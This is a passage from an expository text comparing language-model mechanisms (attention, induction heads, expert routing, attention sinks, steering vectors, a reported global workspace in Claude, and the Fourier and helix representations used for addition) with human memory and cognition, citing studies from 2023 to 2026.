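If exact memory makes models poor predictors of reading times, a model that forgets should do better. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, tested this by training small transformers with and without forgetting. The training text included a lot of speech and writing for children. In the forgetful models, the researchers multiplied each attention weight by a retention value B that depends on the distance d in tokens:

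B(d) = 1, if d < E

B(d) = 1 − ((d − E + 1) / (n − E))^(1/(eα)), if E ≤ d < n

Nothing fades within the first E tokens back, which form a buffer. Here n is the context length, α controls the decay, and e is about 2.718. With E = 10, α = 2 and n = 1,010, retention would be 1 up to nine tokens back, about .72 at ten tokens back and about .35 at 109.

Without a buffer, forgetting made the models worse at predicting text. They also made many spelling mistakes because they lost track of the beginnings of words that consisted of several tokens. People briefly remember the last few words almost perfectly, so the researchers added a buffer of 5 or 10 tokens, about three to seven words.

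This reversed the result, and forgetful models with a 10-token buffer predicted text slightly better than models with perfect memory. They were also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, by 1.0 percentage point after training on 10 million words and by 2.3 points after training on 100 million. The gain in text prediction was no larger than the usual variation between training runs, but it was consistent across pairs of models that started with the same weights and saw the data in the same order.

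However, the forgetful models were worse at predicting reading times, both for 181 people who pressed a key to reveal each word of a story and for ten people whose eye movements researchers tracked as they read newspaper articles.

The result counts against Oh and Linzen's explanation, but it tests only one kind of forgetting. Human forgetting depends on content as well as time, and a reader may remember a character's name for several chapters. Two earlier studies found that a bias towards recent words improved predictions of reading times. One added the bias to a trained model and tuned it to fit the reading times, while the other trained models with ALiBi.

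Thamma and Heilbron think forgetting helps language learning mainly because most links are between nearby words. A model with enough data can learn this from the data, so they expect the benefit to shrink in models that train on billions of words.

### A running summary

Readers who forget the exact words must retain something else to follow a novel. A team led by Roi Reichart and Refael Tikochinski looked for what they retain in fMRI scans of 219 people who listened to stories. *Incremental accumulation of linguistic context in artificial and biological neural networks* (2025) reports that language models predicted the brain activity well only when given a few dozen words of context at most.

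The researchers then combined the recent words with a continually updated summary of the earlier story. This significantly improved predictions of activity in higher brain regions that process information over long periods. Technion's *How the Brain Handles Large Text Units* proposes that the brain processes short stretches of text in parallel, as a model does, but relies on a stored summary for anything longer.

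This is decent evidence that some brain regions carry condensed information about earlier parts of a story. It is weaker evidence about how they produce that information, partly because fMRI tracks blood flow over seconds, too slowly to show the retrieval of single words.

Like people, language models sometimes rely on summaries. Some programs that run them on long tasks replace the older part of the context with a summary when space runs out. The model then loses the exact wording too, but it needs the summary only because the context is full.

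### Induction heads and episodic memory

Attention looks much less foreign next to episodic memory, which is people's memory for particular events. The best evidence concerns induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely. Suppose a text contains the random words "light cat table water" and later "light cat". An induction head makes "table" more likely to come next. In one version, this takes two heads:

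1. At the second "cat", a head in an earlier layer uses "cat" as its query. It finds the first "cat" and retrieves its position.
2. The induction head, in a later layer, uses that position as its query. It finds the token one place further on and copies "table".

The first time the random words appear, there is nothing earlier to match, and an induction head in GPT-2 puts most of its attention weight on the start-of-text marker, a pattern known as an attention sink.

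Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, compare these heads with the contextual maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model of human memory. CMR describes what happens when people study a list of words and then recall them in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall another from nearby in the list, more often a later one than an earlier one. CMR explains this with a mental context that changes gradually:

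t_i = ρ t_{i−1} + β t_i^IN

Here t_i is the context after word i, and t_i^IN is what that word adds. β sets how quickly the context changes, and ρ keeps its size constant. If β is 0.7 and the words have nothing in common, ρ is about 0.71. A word then contributes 0.7 to the context when it appears, 0.5 one word later and 0.36 two words later.

In CMR, each word on the list becomes linked to the context just before it. Recalling "cat" brings back the context from when "cat" appeared, which is similar to the contexts of nearby words. It also adds "cat" to the current context. Only the words after "cat" are linked to contexts that contain it, so recall tends to move forwards.

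Ji-An and colleagues show that these steps closely match the two heads above. A word retrieves its old context, much as the first head retrieves a position, and that context then retrieves a word. Induction heads in trained models behave similarly, giving more weight to tokens near the match and favouring those after it. Across 12 models, CMR fitted the attention of the 20 strongest induction heads with an average error of 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of adjustable parameters.

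The researchers then switched off the 10% of heads that CMR described best. To measure in-context learning, they compared how well a model predicted the 500th token of a text with how well it predicted the 50th, since a model that uses its context should do better on the later token. In most models, switching off these heads reduced this advantage more than switching off the same number of random heads. The effect was especially clear in GPT-2 and Qwen-7B. The Pythia models benefited less from context to begin with.

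Attention heads that resemble CMR, a model of human memory, seem to contribute to in-context learning, unlike many of the brain-like heads that Pinier and colleagues studied. But Ji-An and colleagues point out that the heads may be useful for reasons other than their resemblance to CMR.

The match is also incomplete, because CMR's context is a fading mixture that each new word updates, while a standard transformer gives every token its own position. And CMR is a theory of how people recall lists, so matching it is not the same as matching steps observed in the brain.

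Gershman and colleagues propose that the brain has its own key-value memory, with keys in the medial temporal lobe (which includes the hippocampus) and values in the neocortex. They also say there is no decisive evidence that people ever permanently lose a stored memory. In their view, people forget mainly because they can't find the memory, as when a name is on the tip of the tongue. *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (2026) links attention to the older psychological principle that retrieval works to the extent that a cue overlaps with what a person originally encoded.

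If that is right, human memory and a transformer's context are more alike than the contrast between fading and permanent storage suggests. The idea is difficult to test because a memory that no cue can bring back looks the same as one that is gone. Retrieval by matching a cue has a plausible human counterpart, but the experiments on repeated text show that people cannot keep every word of a long text available in exact form.

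### Weights that stay fixed

A conversation doesn't change a language model's weights, so the model retains nothing from it once the software deletes the text and its keys and values. A person who reads a novel, by contrast, will usually remember some of it a week later. Chatbots with a "memory" feature usually save notes and add them to the context of later conversations, much as a person might keep a diary.

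Amnesia is a partial human parallel to a deployed model's fixed long-term memory. In 1953, a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison kept most of his older knowledge and could hold a conversation, but he could no longer form lasting memories of new events. A deployed model likewise has old knowledge and access to the current conversation, but the conversation doesn't normally change what the model has stored in long-term memory.

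But Molaison could still learn some skills. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while looking at his hand in a mirror, and he improved over several days without remembering that he had practised. Practice during a conversation doesn't change a model's weights. Molaison's case shows that people have partly separate systems for short-term and long-term memory, but his short-term memory was very different from a transformer's. He lost track of new information when distracted, whereas a model can hold hundreds of pages in its context.

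Developers could update the weights after every conversation, but training on new material can damage older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A result that Gershman and colleagues describe helps to explain why. Take a simple linear layer with starting weights W₀, and train it on inputs x₁ to x_N with correction signals e₁ to e_N. For a new input x, its output is:

y = xW₀ + Σ_n (x · x_n) e_n

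The layer adds up all its past corrections, giving more weight to those from similar inputs. This is a key-value memory too, with old inputs as keys and corrections as values. Later training adds new corrections without removing the old ones, though the new ones may cancel them. If an old correction adds 3 to the output and a new one subtracts 3, they have no net effect, but both are still in the sum.

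### How much language children and models get

Models can be useful without learning on the job partly because they learn so much beforehand. Oh and Linzen put a typical English-speaking child's experience at 100 million words at most by the age of 12, and Llama 3's training data at as many as 15 trillion. At the child's rate, reaching 15 trillion would take 1.8 million years. (Meta's figure counts tokens, which are often shorter than words, so the real gap is somewhat smaller.)

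Models can learn grammar from relatively little text. Oh and Linzen report that models trained for the BabyLM Challenge, on no more than 100 million words, learn robust generalisations about language. But training on a child-sized dataset still differs from a child's experience. Thamma and Heilbron's models went through the 10-million-word set about 200 times, for a total of 2 billion words. Children can also see the banana that someone is talking about, so they don't have to learn from text that bananas are yellow.

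The amount of training data affects what models store, even if it differs from human experience only in scale. Large models can memorize long passages word for word, sometimes after only a few exposures, and they store far more names and facts than any reader remembers.

### Models that keep learning

Some experimental models update some of their weights as they process input. In Titans, which Google researchers described in late 2024, a small network learns to produce the right value for each key. Larger prediction errors cause larger changes to its weights, and it gradually discards older information. The published tests used single long inputs, so they don't show that a model can build up knowledge over months of use.

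Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, argue that AI models "learn essentially nothing" after deployment. This is true of most models' weights, but it leaves out what a model can learn within its context. They mainly object that people organise the learning. Engineers choose the data, decide when to switch from one kind of training to another, and build a new model if the old one no longer suits its environment. A toddler with a new toy, by contrast, can decide whether to watch someone else, try things at random or ask for help.

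The proposed design has three parts. System A learns by observing, as a language model does when it predicts text. System B learns by acting and seeing what happens, as in reinforcement learning. System M controls which of them learns, when, and from what data. System A could give System B a simpler description of the world, so that System B has fewer possibilities to try.

Dupoux and colleagues suggest producing System M through two nested learning processes. The inner one, modelled on individual development, would let an agent learn over its lifetime. The outer one, modelled on evolution, would adjust System M and the starting states of the other two systems based on how well such agents did. This could take a lot of computation, since testing a single setting of the outer process means running a whole lifetime of learning. They present the design as a high-level roadmap and say that one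 of the main obstacles is the lack of effective methods for building such systems at scale.

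## How processing is directed inside a model

The controller that Dupoux and colleagues propose would decide what a system learns and when. Current language models have no separate controller, even for directing how they produce a single answer. A standard transformer runs every layer in the same order for every token, whatever the task. Some newer designs select which parts of a layer to run, and in every design the activations affect what each layer does.

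### Executive control in people

Executive control is psychologists' term for the processes that direct a person's thinking. They include goal maintenance (keeping a task in mind), inhibition (holding back a habitual response) and switching (changing from one task to another). Suppose the word "red" appears in blue ink and the task is to name the ink color. A person has to remember the task and resist reading the word. If the task then changes to reading the word, the next answer usually takes longer.

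Earl Miller and Jonathan Cohen proposed in 2001 that the prefrontal cortex holds a goal as a pattern of activity, which biases other brain areas towards processing that serves the goal. In ACT-R, a computer model of the mind that Fan and Lan (2026) review in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, the information currently available triggers several competing rules, and the model selects one according to how useful it is likely to be.

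### Mixture-of-experts routing

Many large models replace most of their feed-forward layers with sets of smaller networks, called experts, and run only a few experts for each token. This adds parameters without adding much computation. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token.

A small router in each of these layers chooses the experts. In a common version, it gives each expert a score, runs the few with the highest scores, and combines their outputs:

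s_i = x · r_i

g_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

output = Σ_i g_i E_i(x)

Here x is the token's activations, r_i is a list of numbers the router learned for expert i, and E_i(x) is that expert's output. The sums cover only the chosen experts.

Suppose a layer has four experts and runs two for each token. For one token, the router's scores are 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, so experts 1 and 2 run. Their weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. If their outputs are 10 and 2, the layer's output is about 7.8. A separate router selects the experts at the next layer.

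Without some correction, the router may use only a few experts. An expert that it picks early gets more training, improves, and so gets picked more. Developers also tend to put experts on different chips, so an unpopular expert leaves a chip idle. One remedy adds a penalty to the training error:

penalty = α N Σ_i f_i P_i

N is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens that go to expert i, P_i is the average probability the router gives it, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts, N times the sum of f_i × P_i is 1 if tokens and probabilities are spread evenly, and 4 if every token goes to one expert with probability 1.

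DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on a bias for each expert, which it adds to the expert's score only when choosing which experts to run. During training, the bias falls for overloaded experts and rises for underused ones. In the example, a bias of −0.3 for expert 2 and +0.3 for expert 3 would change their scores to 0.7 and 0.8, so expert 3 would run instead of expert 2. The weights would still come from the original scores, at about .82 for expert 1 and .18 for expert 3.

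Despite their name, the experts in Mixtral, a model with eight per layer, do not seem to specialize by subject. Its developers found in 2024 that the router sent papers on biology and philosophy to nearly the same mix of experts. The router seemed to respond more to syntax, for instance by sending the spaces that indent computer code to the same experts.

Experts in other models specialise more by subject. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues reported in 2024 that some of the 64 experts in each layer of OLMoE were much more active on scientific papers or computer code than on general text. They suggested that Mixtral's experts may be less distinct because they started as copies of one network. In 2025, Lucas Bandarkar and colleagues found that routing depended heavily on the language of the text in early and late layers, but much less in the middle ones.

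The brain also has specialised regions, and damage to some of them can leave a person unable to recognise faces while much of their other vision still works. These regions are similar from person to person, as the face regions that Dipani and Ratan Murty compared show, but nothing makes expert 5 do the same job in two models trained from different random weights.

The router also has a proposed human counterpart. Daniel Wolpert and Mitsuo Kawato suggested in 1998 that the brain has several models for controlling movement and gives more influence to those that best predict the movement's results. Someone lifting a carton that turns out to be empty could quickly switch from a model for heavy objects to one for light objects. This resembles a router's weighted choice, although a router doesn't test its experts' predictions before choosing. The balancing rule seems less like human cognition,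 because no known human process moves work away from the best-suited brain area just to spread the load evenly.

A router is also a poor match for executive control because it has no goal of its own and works only from the token's current activations. Those activations may reflect a goal, but only if other parts of the model have already encoded it there.

### Attention sinks

Attention heads also direct processing by determining which earlier tokens affect the current one. A head can't give every token zero weight, because softmax makes its weights add up to 1. The induction head in the previous section used the start-of-text marker as a sink, placing its weight there when no other token was relevant.

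Suppose an attention head searches 1,000 tokens for a name, but none is a name and every token scores 0. Each token gets a weight of 0.001, so the head outputs the average of 1,000 irrelevant values. If the text also has a first token that scores 10, that token gets about 0.957 of the weight, and the head adds almost nothing as long as that token's value is close to zero. A token that absorbs weight in this way is called an attention sink. The first token is a convenient place for one because every later token can attend to it.

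Removing the sink spreads its weight over the other tokens. In the example, their share rises from .043 to 1, so the irrelevant output becomes about 23 times larger. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can badly damage a model's predictions. They ran Llama 2 13B on a long book and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty. Perplexity was 5,158 when they kept only the keys and values of the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.4 when they kept those of the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.6, so their content hardly mattered.

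Attention sinks can depend on a few experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, three of the 6,144 experts produce the extreme activations that the sinks rely on. When Zunhai Su and colleagues removed those three in 2025, the model began to produce repetitive, uninformative text.

A simple change to softmax gives a head another way to do nothing:

w_s = exp(z_s) / (exp(b) + Σ_j exp(z_j))

Here z_s is the score of token s, and b is a number that the head learns. The weights can now add up to less than 1. With b = 10 and 1,000 tokens that score 0, they add up to only .043. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, use this method. Zihan Qiu and colleagues at Alibaba instead put a gate after each head that can reduce the head's output. In their tests, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%.

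Attention sinks have no obvious human counterpart, because neurons with nothing to contribute can fire less. In divisive normalisation, a standard account of sensory neurons, each neuron's response is divided by the activity of its neighbours plus a constant. The constant keeps responses low when all the inputs are weak, much as exp(b) does in the formula above. The sink makes up for the lack of such a constant, which brains seem to have and which developers can add to a model without changing much else.

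### Function vectors and steering vectors

The same layers can do different tasks because the activations also carry information about which task to do. Pinier and colleagues' function-vector heads produce some of this information. Eric Todd and colleagues, who introduced function vectors in 2023, showed that it can be moved from one prompt to another:

v = Σ_k ā_k

h_new = h + v

Here ā_k is the average output of head k at the last token of prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving opposites, and h is the model's activations at a chosen layer in a new run. The sum covers a small set of heads.

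Given a word with no examples or instructions, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, produced the answer the task required 5.5% of the time, averaged over six tasks. Adding the function vector for the task raised this to 57.5%. The vector often made the model do the right task, but it was far from a complete substitute for examples.

A steering vector usually changes tone or attitude instead. Researchers often compute it as the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of text, then add it with a chosen strength α:

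v = mean(h on polite text) − mean(h on rude text)

h_new = h + αv

If activations have two components and average (3, 1) for polite text and (1, 2) for rude text, the difference v is (2, −1). Adding αv with α = 0.5 changes an activation of (0, 4) to (1, 3.5). In 2023, Alexander Turner and colleagues subtracted GPT-2's activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference to the model's activations as it continued the prompt "I hate you because". One continuation was about how beautiful the other person was.

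Steering is less dependable than such examples suggest. When Daniel Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors for dozens of behaviours in 2024, the effect varied greatly between inputs, and for some behaviours it was the opposite of what was intended on nearly half of them. Larger values of α can also make the text incoherent. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, writing an instruction in the prompt controlled models better than any of the steering methods tested.

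In people, the closest thing to adding a vector is brain stimulation. Michel Desmurget and colleagues reported in 2009 that stimulating patients' parietal cortex during surgery made them want to move a hand or their lips. But a surgeon's electrode activates whatever neurons are nearby, rather than replaying a pattern recorded while the patient was doing something else. Experiments on mice come closer. In 2012, Xu Liu and colleagues tagged neurons that were active while mice learned to fear one box, and found that activating the same neurons with light in a different box made the mice freeze.

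A verbal instruction works differently, because the listener has to understand it and can refuse. In a model, instructions and steering vectors may affect processing in similar ways, since Blank and colleagues found that "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector. A model's own heads also compute function vectors from examples, without a researcher's involvement. The goal patterns that Miller and Cohen describe are a plausible human counterpart to that process. Researchers can also copy a function vector from one run into another, but this is not a way the model directs itself.

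### A global workspace in Claude

None of these mechanisms looks much like a person holding a thought in mind and deciding what to do with it. A July 2026 study claims that something closer to this has emerged in Claude.

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s. In the theory, many specialised processes in the brain run in parallel without awareness. Some information gains access to a shared workspace with limited capacity, which broadcasts it to the other processes. The person can then talk about it and use it for whatever they are doing. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the sign of this broadcast in the brain, called ignition. About a quarter of a second after an image appears, activity either surges and spreads widely or quickly dies away.

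Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the information in Claude that the model is in a position to say. Their method, the Jacobian lens, works like this:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

J is a table of the rates at which the final layer's activations change with those of an earlier layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts and over the current and later tokens. The norm step rescales the result, and W converts it into scores for words. Each word has a direction in the earlier layer, and moving the activations along that direction makes the model, on average, more likely to say the word at some point. The researchers call combinations of a few such directions the J-space. These combinations account for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

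When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on an animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the J-space, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained it. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the intended answer for 70% of the two-step questions in a set of 50.

The J-space seems to matter much more for some tasks than for others. In another test, the researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space:

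| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage changes language (with a French sentence added) | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar across eight passages. Claude evidently uses other information about the language to write Spanish, but not to answer questions about it. This resembles the difference between speaking grammatically and being able to explain the grammar.

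Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, across a wide band of layers, cut accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero. The model could still judge sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Its accuracy on maths problems fell less when it wrote out its working, presumably because the text held the intermediate results instead.

### Does the workspace do the job of executive control?

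The study includes evidence on all three parts of executive control. In the test of goal maintenance, Claude copied a sentence about a painting while following an instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits, and "orange" appeared in the J-space in the middle of the word "crookedly". When Claude was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers.

Some evidence on inhibition comes from *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues that Anthropic invited. The commentary describes a test in which Claude read about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, then had to name either the country they suggested or a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the workspace, or J-space, barely affected Claude's ability to name France. But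 when Claude had to name a different country, it failed to avoid France about five times as often. The early J-space therefore seems to help Claude hold back the obvious answer.

This control is imperfect. A concept appeared in the J-space more often when Claude was told to ignore it than when it wasn't mentioned. People have the same trouble when told not to think of a white bear.

To study switching, the researchers gave the model lists that changed category every 20 words. After a change from animals to colours, for example, the animal words soon dropped out of the J-space. People usually slow down when they change tasks, but a standard transformer runs the same number of layers for each token, so any drop in its performance from switching must appear as errors.

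The workspace's capacity is also limited. About 25 word directions are active at a time, but many name parts of the same idea. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present across all the workspace layers combined, and one or two in any single layer. Estimates for human working memory are typically three or four items. Claude was also worse at multi-step arithmetic in its J-space while holding another concept there, although Dehaene and Naccache call the effect moderate.

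The evidence for ignition is less clear. Gurnee and colleagues blended the input for two country names in different proportions. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, they jumped from one country to the other. But this jump occurred in the activations as a whole, and it became sharp only somewhat sooner in the J-space. So the result could show only that the model sorts unclear input into categories, not that the two countries compete for a place in a workspace.

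### Objections to the workspace claim

The method may exaggerate how special the J-space is. In the invited commentary, Patrick Butlin and colleagues point out that the lens selects directions with large effects on later words, so wide influence inside the model is partly to be expected. They accept that Claude has a privileged set of representations, but want more evidence that these form a single stream, with shared rules for what enters it and what happens next. Representations useful for arithmetic and those useful for fiction might each have wide effects through separate mechanisms.

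Two results reduce the concern about selection. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a representation of the unstated middle step without using the lens, then split it into a J-space part and the rest. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended on 61% of questions, although that part typically held only 10–15% of the variance. Swapping the rest did so on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers prevented it from affecting the J-space.

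The other experiment tested workspace heads, the attention heads that pass J-space content between tokens. The researchers switched off the 1% that did this best, then placed a concept in Claude's activations and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude named the concept 9% of the time, down from 54%. Switching off the same number of random heads had no such effect. This is good evidence of shared machinery, though Butlin and colleagues note that each head might carry only part of the J-space.

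Independent evidence is mixed so far. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and two of his students tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open model. Nanda reports in the same commentary that they reproduced several findings, including a weak effect of swaps on what the model said it was thinking of. Their tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because they made a mistake or because Qwen is a weaker model. On two-step facts, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. So swapping "France" might work only because its direction resembles the one for "Paris". In Claude, swaps of the middle step took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which is evidence against that explanation in Claude's case.

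The lens also detects only concepts that fit in one token, and the workspace is built differently from the brain's. The brain can keep a thought active through loops between areas, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once per token and can continue a line of thought only through later tokens, which have access to earlier activations. The theory also assumes that the rest of the brain consists of separate specialised modules, and Gurnee and colleagues did not show that this is true of the rest of Claude.

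It is also unsettled whether global workspace theory is right about people. In 2025, a collaboration that included supporters of the theory published tests on 256 people. The tests found signs in the prefrontal cortex of the images people saw, but mostly did not find the second burst of activity that the theory predicted when an image disappeared. If the theory is wrong about people, Claude could fit it and still work differently from them.

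Even so, the case for a human counterpart is stronger for Claude's J-space than for routing or attention sinks. The J-space holds information that the model can report, keep in mind and use for different tasks, and changing that information changes the model's answers as global workspace theory predicts. How information gets into the J-space is still unknown. In LIDA, a computer model based on the theory, groups of processes compete for the workspace, and the results of each broadcast affect which groups get in later, according to Fan and Lan. Gurnee and colleagues showed that a question can bring a line's length or a word's part of speech into the J-space, but they have not found the mechanism that selects it.

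## How language models do arithmetic

For most tasks, researchers know more about what information a model uses than about the steps it takes. Arithmetic is the main exception, because several groups have traced how models add two numbers. Most of the procedures they propose differ from the one schools teach.

### Addition as rotation

This research began with very small transformers trained on modular addition, in which numbers start again from 0 when they reach a limit called the modulus. On a clock, for example, five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* that these networks learned to turn each number into an angle and add the angles.

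At first the networks memorised their training examples. The rotation procedure then developed gradually, and later training removed the memorised answers. The change looked sudden from the outside because the networks failed on new sums for a long time and then began to get them right.

The same procedure can find the last digit of 36 + 59. The modulus is 10, so each digit is a tenth of a turn, or 36°, from the next:

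1. The 6 becomes 6 × 36° = 216°, and the 9 becomes 9 × 36° = 324°.
2. The angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn and 180°.
3. Dividing 180° by 36° gives 5.

The network represents each angle as a point on a circle, using its cosine and sine. It therefore needs trigonometric identities to add two angles:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The cosine and sine of 216° are about −0.81 and −0.59, and those of 324° are about 0.81 and −0.59. The angle-addition identities give the sum a cosine of −1 and a sine of 0, which is the point at 180°.

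To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. If the correct digit is 5, it scores 1, but 4 and 6 score 0.81, so a little noise could produce the wrong answer. More circles make this less likely. On a circle with a period of 2, even numbers are at 0° and odd ones at 180°, so 5 scores 1 while 4 and 6 score −1. Across both circles, 5 scores a total of 2, 3 and 7 come next with 1.31, and 4 and 6 have −0.19. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the networks Nanda and colleagues studied used between three and eight frequencies, and that different training settings can produce different circuits for the same task.

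*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that small transformers can also multiply this way, using exponents to turn modular multiplication into addition. With a modulus of 7, for example, 2 is equivalent to 3² and 6 to 3³. To multiply them, we add the exponents and get 3⁵, or 243, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. People used to multiply with tables of logarithms in much the same way, so this part of the procedure has a human counterpart, though one that relies on a tool.

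### Fourier features in language models

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found something like these circles in GPT-2-XL, which they had fine-tuned to add numbers up to 260. There was little reason to expect this in a language model, because ordinary addition doesn't start again from 0. The model was right on 99.7% of new sums.

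Fourier features are parts of a model's activations that rise and fall like waves as a number increases. The period is the distance between neighboring peaks. A wave with a period of 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and a wave with a period of 10 carries information about the last digit. Waves with much longer periods roughly indicate a number's size.

When GPT-2-XL added 15 and 93, one of its layers raised the scores of all even numbers. Other components raised the scores of numbers ending in 8 or of numbers near 108. The sum of the five strongest waves in the output was enough to pick out 108.

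The researchers then filtered out waves to see whether the model needed them. The table shows its accuracy after each change. Short periods in the table are about 10 or less.

| Waves removed | From attention and feed-forward layers | From attention layers only | From feed-forward layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods | 5.9% | 99.1% | 35.9% |
| Short periods | 27.1% | 78.4% | 98.1% |

The feed-forward layers seem to work out the approximate size of the answer, while the attention layers mostly determine the last digit. The errors fit this too. Without long waves in the feed-forward layers, the model tended to be off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in the attention layers, it was off by less than 6.

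These waves come from training on ordinary text. The same network, trained only on sums from random weights, didn't develop short waves. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by 1. A smaller version, GPT-2-small, reached 54% when trained this way, but 100% when the researchers gave it the pre-trained model's starting representations of tokens and left the rest random. Models presumably learn waves with these periods from text because people write numbers in base 10.

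Other models develop very similar waves. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models from three families and found that the 63 strongest frequencies in their number tokens were the same. Probes built from waves also recovered numbers from most layers of six models, usually with more than 90% accuracy, even when the numbers appeared in ordinary sentences. Probes can't show that a model uses the waves, but Štefánik and colleagues also report that making the waves more regular can reduce arithmetic errors.

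### The helix and the Clock algorithm

Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the circles with a straight line to describe how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent numbers. A circle and a line together make a helix, like a spiral staircase. The angle gives a number's place in the cycle, and the height gives its size. Their version has four circles:

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

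Here a is the number and T is the period. The brackets hold nine values, one for the line and two for each circle, and C is a table that converts them into the model's activations.

Each number on the circle with a period of 100 is 3.6° from the next, so 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°. These angles add up to 342°, which represents 95. This method needs no carrying because the numbers are not split into tens and units. A person who adds the digits separately gets 15 from 6 and 9, and must carry the extra ten when adding 3 and 5.

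The large circle isn't precise enough on its own, because an error of 10° moves the answer by almost three numbers. On the circle with a period of 10, the same error moves the answer less than a third of the way to the next digit.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call the procedure the Clock algorithm, and in GPT-J it goes like this:

1. The model represents each number as a helix at that number's own token.
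2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for the sum.
4. Feed-forward layers 19 to 27 use that helix to raise the score of the right answer.

The evidence for the first step is strong. The researchers gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then patched in activations for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 8.34 points. Patching in the nine-value helix instead raised it by 7.21 points, 86% as much. An ordinary polynomial with nine terms raised it by only 3.09. The helix therefore seems to capture most of the information about a number that the model uses when it adds.

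The third step is less certain. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough for it to complete 80% of the sums. Replacing those neurons' inputs with fitted combinations of lines and waves preserved roughly 75% of that performance. But the researchers could not isolate the trigonometry itself. They found two helices going in and the helix of the sum coming out, but not exactly how the layers in between produced it.

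The helix of the sum also mattered less in Llama than in GPT-J or Pythia, so the Clock algorithm explains Llama least well. Llama was the most accurate of the three, getting 98.0% of the sums right, compared with 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia.

Llama seems to use the same machinery for questions about the calendar. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, although it represents the months in a circle and could have moved six places around it. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in one layer that contribute to such sums across all their tasks, in separate groups for different periods. The model therefore calculates with a circle for ordinary numbers but not for months, where a circle would seem most natural and a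 person might well count around the year.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The two paths that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku divide the computation in a similar way. On the path for approximate size, one feature responds to adding a number near 57, the next to adding a number near 36 to one near 60, and the last to a sum near 92.

The other path deals only with last digits. A feature for numbers ending in 9 activates a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

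If this is how the paths combine, the approximate total only has to be within 5 of the right answer. If the approximate total had been 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85, and Claude would have been wrong by exactly 10. Zhou and colleagues found that all of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's errors on the sums they tested were multiples of 10, as were 93% of GPT-J's. But a student who forgets to carry also gets 85, so we can't tell from the errors alone which procedure produced them.

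Claude uses the feature for 6 + 9 even in text that doesn't look like a sum. In one test, it predicted the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so the model had to add 36 to 1959 to get 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model has a reusable step for adding last digits and hasn't just memorised whole sums.

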